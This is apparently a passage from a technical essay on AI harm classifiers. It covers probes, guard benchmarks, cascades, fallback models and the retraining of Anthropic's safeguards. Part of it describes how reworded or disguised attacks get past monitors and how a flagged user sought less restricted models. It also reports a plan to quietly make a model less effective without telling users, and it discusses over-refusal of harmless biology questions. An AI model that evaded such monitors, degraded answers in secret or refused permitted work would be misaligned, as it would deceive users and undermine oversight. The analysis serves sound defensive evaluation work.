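The near-miss percentages are consistent with the probe flagging 10 of 149 requests and 7 of 61 conversations. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12% for requests and from 6% to 22% for conversations. The ordinary requests in the test were all about coding, while none of those used to set the threshold were. The 0.7% figure may therefore be too high for general chat, which looks less like hacking than coding requests do.

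The prompted models have no threshold to adjust, so eight other prompts were tried instead. Some reduced misses and others reduced false positives, but none beat the original on both. Changing the probe's design had a larger effect. A typical version of the best design had a weighted test error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe. Picking the best of 100 random starting points usually lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

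### What happened when the weights changed

In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the probes missed too many attacks, but they published both sets of results. For the selected design, these were:

| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary requests flagged | Near-miss requests flagged | Near-miss conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
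|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.01% | 1.64% | 16.71% | 69.61% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 42.46% |

Of the published evidence, this comes closest to directly measuring the trade-off for one hazard. Raising the weight halved the missed short attacks and roughly tripled the false positives on both ordinary and near-miss requests. The false positive rate rose by 4.7 percentage points on near-misses but only 0.5 on ordinary requests, because near-misses started from a much higher rate. The comparison is imperfect because changing the weight may also have changed which starting point was selected for the probe.

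If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the higher weight produces about 600 extra false positives on ordinary requests for each extra short attack caught. The lower weight treats a miss as 200 times as bad as a false positive, and the higher weight treats it as 1,000 times as bad, so we would expect a ratio between those two numbers. A developer who thinks a successful cyberattack is much worse than 1,000 false positives should lower the threshold further.

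The choice of weights also reversed the ranking of the classifiers. With a weight of 5, Flash had the lowest weighted error, followed by Pro and then the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe came first, then Pro, then Flash. Flash and Pro each made the same errors under both weights, so only their scoring changed. Saying that one harm classifier is better than another therefore means little without stating the weights, unless it does better on every kind of error.

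### Misses that a benchmark doesn't predict

Even at the higher weight, the probe missed 42% of reworded attacks, five times its rate for short attacks. The researchers checked that Gemini's answers to these prompts were still harmful, so the rewording hadn't made the requests innocent. The probe would have met a 10% ceiling on missed short attacks despite missing far more of the reworded ones.

Other guards have similar problems. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial changes to harmful answers made seven guards reverse their correct verdicts on an average of 16.4% of those answers. A targeted fix reduced this to 3.4%.

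A miss also matters more if the main model would have answered the request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the main model refused as one it answered, depending on the monitor and the wording of the requests. An overall miss rate includes catches of requests that the model would have refused anyway, so it understates how often dangerous answers reach users.

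*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using monitors set to flag as many harmless prompts as the main model refused. This suggests developers should test the classifier and the main model together, because if both rely on the same clues, adding the classifier protects users less than you would expect from its miss rate alone.

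Training can reduce errors, but adding near-misses (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) doesn't always help. Karne trained a guard on several wordings of each harmful request and on matching harmless requests. Its recall rose from 24% to 89% on harmful requests that the main model answered. Adding near-misses from an existing benchmark instead cancelled the guard's gains on other tests, because the guard learned to treat certain kinds of wording as a sign that a request was harmless. In Sharma and colleagues' work, by contrast, harmless chemistry examples reduced missed detections, perhaps because they covered harmless purposes in detail, which made wording alone a less useful shortcut.

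### Eighteen guards on one benchmark

The Gemini study covers only one company's classifiers and one hazard. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The harmful prompts covered nine categories, including cybersecurity, hate speech and extremism, and the harmless ones came from WildChat. Four models wrote reasoning and answers for these prompts, which the guards also judged.

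PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 score on prompts, 91.2%, with a missed-detection rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. This trade-off, which Wu and colleagues call balanced, is balanced only if harmful requests are about as common as harmless ones. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, PolyGuard-8B would catch about 90 of them and flag about 91,000 harmless requests. Its false-positive rate is about ninety times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed.

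The other guards' error rates varied widely. Wu and colleagues plot both error rates for all 18 guards but tabulate only F1 scores, which limit what the rates can be. LlamaGuard-1 had a higher miss rate than false-positive rate and scored 39.9%, so it must have missed between about 60% and 75% of harmful prompts. The smaller ShieldGemma model had a higher false-positive rate than miss rate and scored 49.4%, so it must have flagged more than half of the harmless prompts and missed over a third of the harmful ones. That is worse than random guessing, so the test set-up may not have suited it. Across the guards, miss rates ranged from under 10% to over 60%, and false-positive rates from under 10% to over 50%.

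A guard that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 score of about 70%, and five of the 18 real guards scored lower. This is another reason to distrust F1 as a guide to deployment.

The guards were generally worse at judging what models wrote than what users asked. Their average F1 score was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on answers, missing 10.6% of the harmful ones and flagging 14.8% of the harmless ones. A developer who checks both prompts and answers therefore can't assume that the two checks have the same error rates.

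Four of the guards can also name the category of a harmful prompt, but they did this badly. PolyGuard-8B's F1 score was 91.2% for detecting harm but only 16.6% for naming its category. The best guard at naming categories, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, reached 62.3%. A developer can't apply a stricter threshold to one hazard, such as biological weapons, if the guard often assigns those requests to another category. Training and testing a separate score for that hazard would be safer than relying on a general guard's category labels.

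Wu and colleagues also found that nearly all the guards failed on one type of disguised prompt. PolyGuard's F1 score fell to 4.6% on these prompts, so it missed almost all the harmful ones. The best score was only 55.0%, from the larger LlamaGuard-3 model.

### Failures that a new threshold can fix

A classifier misses some harmful requests because it can't tell them from harmless ones, and others because its threshold is in the wrong place. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) separates these causes for languages with little text online, using three chat models rather than standalone classifiers. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

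In one study, researchers averaged each model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts in ten widely used languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harm score. In most of the low-resource languages, a random harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in English, so a threshold that worked for English was too high. Much of the problem was therefore the placement of the threshold, since the models still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts reasonably well.

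Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the widely used languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. If the classifier flagged a prompt, they shifted the main model's activations towards refusal. If it didn't, they removed the component that encourages refusal. Averaging their results over the six languages gives:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Harmful prompts not flagged and not refused | Harmful prompts flagged but still not refused |
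|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% → 91% | 10% → 11% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% → 63% | 14% → 20% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 48% | 6% → 7% | 26% | 26% |

Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts rose by about 20 percentage points, while its refusals of harmless ones rose by only about one. This is a far better trade-off than lowering a threshold usually produces, because the old behaviour was badly suited to these languages. Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts rose more, but it also refused noticeably more harmless prompts.

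Aziz and colleagues conclude that calibrating the threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's. In most of Qwen's failures, the classifier had already flagged the prompt correctly and the model answered anyway, so lowering the threshold would not help.

Their conclusion about Gemma seems a little optimistic. They had already calibrated the threshold on examples from each language, and both the harmful prompts that still got through and the harmless prompts that the method had started to refuse tended to lie near it. Moving the threshold further would catch more of the harmful prompts but also refuse more of the harmless ones.

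A separate harm classifier can block a flagged request directly instead of nudging the main model towards refusing, which would eliminate the failures in the last column. For Qwen, at most about 12% of harmful prompts would then be unflagged and unrefused, instead of 37% unrefused. But every harmless request the classifier flagged would also be refused, including those the main model would have answered despite the nudge.

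Developers should test the threshold separately for each language and kind of input. With 64 labelled examples in Swahili, half of them harmful, a developer may be able to adjust the threshold to prevent many misses while adding few false refusals. But 32 harmful examples are too few to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, which takes at least 59 even if the classifier catches them all.

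### Refusals by category

None of these studies fully measures how reducing missed detections for one hazard affects false refusals on other topics. Kramár and colleagues come closest, but their near-misses all concern cybersecurity, so their results don't show whether a stricter hacking classifier also refuses more questions about chemistry, medicine or locks. The classifier flagged only 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, which resemble hacking more than those topics do, so its effect on them is probably small.

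Wu and colleagues divide their harmful prompts into nine categories but don't categorize their harmless ones, so their false-positive rates can't show whether a guard is refusing nurses, novelists or programmers. Karne sets every threshold on one pool of ordinary conversations, and Aziz and colleagues report harmless refusals by language but not by topic. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5's biology classifier instead omit the miss rate.

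Pooling harmless requests matters because the false refusal rate depends heavily on which ones researchers choose. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that 26% of 100 harmless prompts, chosen to match harmful ones, went unanswered when a guard model screened them, and the same share when a probe did. With no effective filter, the main model refused 8%, so the filters accounted for most of the refusals. In everyday conversations, a probe or guard might flag fewer than one in a hundred.

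A developer could fill the gap with a fairly small experiment, using one classifier with a separate score for biological weapons, a few hundred harmless near-misses for each of several hazards, and a large sample of ordinary traffic. The developer would lower the biological threshold in steps and count the refusals in each group. If the Gemini results carry over, refusals should rise most among harmless biology questions, much less in ordinary chat, and hardly at all among harmless questions about hacking. There is less reason to expect the added refusals to stay mostly within biology if the classifier uses a softmax shared between hazards or a single "unsafe" score.

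## Making a false positive cheaper with second checks and fallback models

A developer who wants to catch nearly every request about one hazard has to set the classifier's threshold low, and many of the people it flags will have harmless questions in the same field. So far, most flags have led to a refusal. If a flag leads only to a second check or an answer from a weaker model, each false positive does less damage, and the developer can tolerate more of them.

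### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap classifier (the screen) reads everything, and a costlier one (the judge) reads only what the screen has flagged. The system refuses a request only if both flag it. Suppose the screen catches 98% of hazardous requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Of the requests it passes on, the judge catches 95% of the hazardous ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. For the whole system, this gives

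missed detections: 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

false refusals: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

In a million requests, of which 100 are hazardous, the numbers are:

| | Hazardous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Screen flags | 98 | about 50,000 |
| Judge flags too | about 93 | about 500 |

Compared with refusing everything the screen flags, adding the judge causes about 5 more misses and prevents about 49,500 false refusals, or roughly 10,000 for each extra miss. That is worthwhile for a developer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the ratio that Kramár and colleagues' weights imply at this base rate. At the ratio of 21,000 from the epidemic example, the extra misses outweigh the prevented refusals, so the judge needs a lower threshold.

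The judge can clear a request that the screen flagged, but it can't catch one that the screen let through. A developer with a 1% ceiling on misses can't use this screen, because it already misses 2%. The ceiling also has to hold for the two stages together, so the developer should test them as a single classifier on held-out hazardous requests.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The multiplication is exact if the developer measured the judge's 95% and 1% on requests that the screen flagged. If the developer measured them on unscreened requests, multiplying assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent within each class. For example, the judge must be no more likely to flag harmless requests that the screen flagged than other harmless requests.

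That assumption is usually too optimistic, because harmless requests that look harmful are hard for both classifiers. In the worst case, every harmless request that the judge would flag is among the 5% that the screen flags, and the system refuses 1% of harmless requests, twenty times the estimate. Overlap affects the miss rate much less. The miss rate stays between 5% and 7%, and is lowest when both classifiers miss the same requests. So the developer should measure the judge's false positives on requests that the screen has flagged.

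Kramár and colleagues report that pairing a probe with a prompted Gemini model gave the best accuracy at low cost. Their figures for the separate classifiers show why the thresholds matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash could review only what the selected probe flagged at its usual threshold, with the system refusing only what both flagged. Each classifier alone misses 8.58% of short attacks, so the pair would miss between 8.58% and about 17%. It would also miss at least 42% of reworded attacks, because the probe alone misses that many. In return, the share of near-miss requests flagged would fall from 6.71% to about 0.9% if the errors were independent, and by less if they weren't.

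A probe therefore makes a better screen at a lower threshold, where it sends far more requests to the judge. The developer can also treat very high probe scores as final and send only the middle range to the judge, much like the band between answering and refusing in Chow's rule. The judge then can't reverse the probe's most confident flags, which prevents some misses but leaves some false refusals uncorrected.

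### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses the linear probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss described earlier as its screen. They ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. These rates nearly match those in the invented example.

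The judge is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it reads the answer together with the request. An answer about "food flavorings" may look harmless without the request, in which the user asked the model to use that phrase for chemical ingredients.

The judge doesn't decide alone. The final score combines its logit with the probe's:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_judge

If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the judge gives it −4, the combined score is −0.7. If the probe's logit is 6 instead, the combined score is 1.5. With a threshold of zero, the system would allow the first exchange and block the second, although the judge scored both as harmless.

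Keeping the probe's score is useful because its errors differ from the judge's. On the 7,000 weapons exchanges mentioned earlier, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and it used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

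The comparison covers four systems. The oldest checks requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads both together. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and the final system replaces that smaller classifier with the probe. Compute is measured relative to the oldest system. High-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that worked on most of the testers' eight questions.

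| System | Refused in real traffic | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 0.073% | 100% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.00878 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.00505 |

Sharma and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, so Anthropic describes the final one as an 87% improvement. But most of that drop came before the cascade. The oldest system in the table, which has the same basic design as the original, already had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

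Adding a screen to the exchange classifier barely changed refusals, from 0.038% to 0.036%. Correlated errors would produce this result, because the screen usually flags the same exchanges that the judge would wrongly flag. The main saving was in compute, which fell by a factor of 5.4, and a newer judge alone accounted for a threefold reduction. A cascade can still reduce refusals indirectly if the developer uses the saved compute for a judge that would need too much compute to run on every exchange.

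In the two-stage cascade, the screen used about 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. The probe eliminates nearly all of that compute.

The final system refuses slightly more requests than two of its predecessors, including about 140 more per million than the two-stage cascade. One possible reason is that the probe contributes more than half of the final score and flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

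The final system also had the lowest vulnerability rate, but this is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. Testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time at the two-stage cascade's rate, and about 12% of the time even at the oldest system's rate. These percentages treat the queries as independent, which is generous because testers build on earlier attempts. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system, whereas four of the oldest system's vulnerabilities did. The final system is probably more robust than the oldest one, but it may not be more robust than the two-stage cascade.

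### A topic filter followed by a monitor

In OpenAI's cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first does the simpler task of deciding whether content is related to biology. Only if it is does a more compute-intensive monitor check whether the content is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues' own screen looks for attempts to get around the safeguards instead.

A topic is easier to recognise than a dangerous purpose, so a topic filter should miss few plainly worded hazardous requests. It could miss one that disguises its subject, as in the food flavourings example. By design, it also sends nearly every harmless biology question to the monitor. If 3% of traffic concerned biology, the monitor would have to check about 3% of traffic.

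The filter therefore does little to help the vaccine researcher. It keeps recipes and travel questions from reaching the monitor, which would almost never have flagged them anyway. Whether a harmless biology question gets an answer depends almost entirely on the monitor's false-positive rate for biology, which can be far higher than its rate across all traffic.

### What a fallback changes

Suppose again that refusing a harmless request costs 1 and answering a hazardous one costs 20. An answer from the weaker fallback model costs a harmless user only 0.1, while an attacker who gets one can do a fifth of the harm, so it costs 4. If p is the probability that the request is hazardous, the expected costs are

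answer: 20p

fall back: 0.1(1 − p) + 4p

refuse: 1 − p

The developer should answer when p is below about 0.6%, use the fallback between 0.6% and 18%, and refuse above 18%. Without a fallback, the developer should refuse above 4.8%. The fallback makes each false positive less harmful, so the filter should intervene at a probability almost eight times lower, and a higher false-positive rate can be a sensible result.

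Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends on how much the weaker model helps attackers. If it helps them as much as the stronger model, falling back is never better than answering normally. If a miss is weighted 20,000 instead of 20 and the weaker model still allows a fifth of the harm, the developer should refuse outright when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.02%. When a miss could be catastrophic, a fallback makes sense only if the weaker model would give an attacker almost no help.

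The harm a false positive does to the user also depends on whether the user is told. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, drew attention to another safeguard that Anthropic announced when it launched Claude Fable 5. For requests connected with developing competing AI models, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user, instead of visibly switching models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Wrongly flagged users who aren't told may trust a bad answer, which can be worse than a refusal, whereas a visible switch would let them rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

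### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic wasn't yet confident in its classifier when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it sent flagged requests to a fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, which was then its next most capable model. Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

That figure counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which counts requests. If each session contained 20 requests and requests were flagged at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. But flags depend on what the user works on, so a programmer might never see one, while a biologist might see one in every session.

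Rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that users also reported harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task.

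The joke had some basis, because the launch filter also flagged elementary biology questions. The fallback model usually made this tolerable for someone who wanted one answer, but it helped less when someone's work stopped halfway through a long task.

### What fell by 85%

For the August retraining of the biology classifier, Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules and generated fresh training data from them. The retraining was meant to let questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology through far more often. Requests that the classifier still flagged now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

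Accounts differ on what fell by 85%. Constantin first says that "blocked questions" fell by about 85%, then applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic's original August post clearly applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across the company's products, as measured in its own tests.

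Both of Anthropic's statements can be roughly right only if research questions caused very few of the original fallbacks, or if fallbacks on them fell by a similar amount. For example, if elementary questions caused 80 of every 100 fallbacks at launch and research questions caused the other 20, an 85% drop in only the elementary ones would leave 32 fallbacks, a total reduction of 68%. Neither statement gives a false-positive rate, because neither includes the number of harmless biology questions people asked.

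Anthropic said the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous research. If the old classifier had caught 99% of dangerous biology requests and the new one caught 97%, that description would fit both, even though misses had tripled. Without a figure for missed detections, outsiders can't tell whether the retraining produced a much better trade-off curve or whether part of the improvement came from accepting more misses.

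### Changes since August

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, keeping the biology safeguards but changing the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the changed safeguards as another cascade. A probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block it. This is close to OpenAI's design, since the probe is in effect a topic filter.

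Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards should intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The old classifier was following its rules correctly when it blocked these requests, so allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

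The new rule is still a sensible way to separate requests that only look harmful from those that are, because defenders usually have the source code of the program they want to protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Fable 5.1 therefore continues to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, although Anthropic accepts that some of these searches are innocent. It also sends requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to a weaker model.

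According to the system card, the new classifiers catch every harmful example in Anthropic's own cybersecurity test. This result measures missed detections, but a perfect score can't show how much room for error remains. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch, but still more than with Opus 5.

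One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the remaining flags lower performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1's score includes the fallback models' contribution, so the fallback didn't make up the whole loss.

### Was the broad filter justified?

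Anthropic defends the launch filter by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. This is a strong argument, because more than 95% of sessions never triggered the safeguards, and those users got a better model sooner. Even a biologist whose question was wrongly flagged and answered by Opus 4.8 was usually no worse off than if Fable 5 hadn't come out yet.

The researchers' complaints are harder to dismiss where the fallback isn't a good substitute. Anthropic itself says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its safeguards could also interrupt work already under way. The defence hardly applies to elementary biology, such as how babies are made, because textbooks explain it and an answer would have given an attacker nothing. Anthropic fixed much of this within two months, which suggests that it could have exempted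 at least the simplest topics before the launch. Such exemptions might have helped attackers disguise requests, but Anthropic doesn't make this argument.

The strength of the defence also depends on how dangerous Fable 5 is compared with the fallback. Anthropic says the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. In tests of Mythos 5.1 for the system card, biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for its help with catastrophic scenarios. A 2 means specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Experts who had also tested Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

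These ratings don't compare the models with Opus 5, which now answers flagged biology questions. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and human experts averaged 0.22. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test. If only those skills mattered, sending an attacker to Opus 5 would achieve very little. Anthropic is more worried about long tasks with many steps, where the gap may be larger. Opus models also have their own biology safeguards, so a flagged request may not get an answer.

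Developers also have to reconsider the fallback as models improve. On a protein-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, higher than the 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. A developer who automatically sends flagged requests to the newest model in a cheaper range could soon have a fallback as capable as the model it replaces. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has avoided this by keeping the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its classifiers fire so consistently. This limits the extra danger from Fable 5.1, but defenders also get little benefit from the new model on flagged tasks.

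Later evidence gives some support to Anthropic's caution about research questions. CBS News (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for a project that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request. The user then tried to reach less restricted models, which is a reason to worry about fallback models too.

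The broad filter seems a reasonable stopgap for research biology but a poor one for school biology. The cases in the threat report involve specialised research, so letting elementary questions through would have had little effect on them.

### Verified access

Sending every virology question to a weaker model serves virologists poorly. When a developer can't tell from the text of a question whether it should be answered, they can find out who is asking.

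Suppose one in 1,000 virology requests from the public is hazardous. A vetting process rejects 95% of the people who would send hazardous requests and 10% of the others. If the people it approves send requests at the same rates as before, the odds of a hazard fall by a factor of 18, to about one in 18,000. A false refusal also harms a professional more, perhaps ten times as much as it harms a curious member of the public. Answering the public is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a member of the public. For vetted professionals, that limit rises to about 180,000 times as bad. The developer can therefore justify a much higher threshold for vetted professionals with the same classifier.

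Anthropic has two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The life sciences programme lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. When Anthropic announced the model in September, it had enrolled only the first participants, in collaboration with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invites life scientists and security teams to apply.

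Vetting adds information that neither stage of a cascade can get from the text, but it can be wrong. The user in the chikungunya case belonged to a real research institute, so a check that only confirmed people's jobs would have approved them. According to Leong, Anthropic says that people rarely ask outright for a weapon and more often seek specialised help one step at a time. Vetting therefore has to consider the institution and the project, which takes longer and will probably exclude some small laboratories with harmless aims.

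Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts. Anthropic requires users of Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. It may then notice a pattern across many requests, but only after the model has answered them.

A fallback can also apply to a whole account instead of a single request. Leong reports that Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Users can't get around this restriction by rephrasing a request, but a false positive does more harm, because a wrongly suspected scientist loses access to the better models for every question, including those unrelated to biology.
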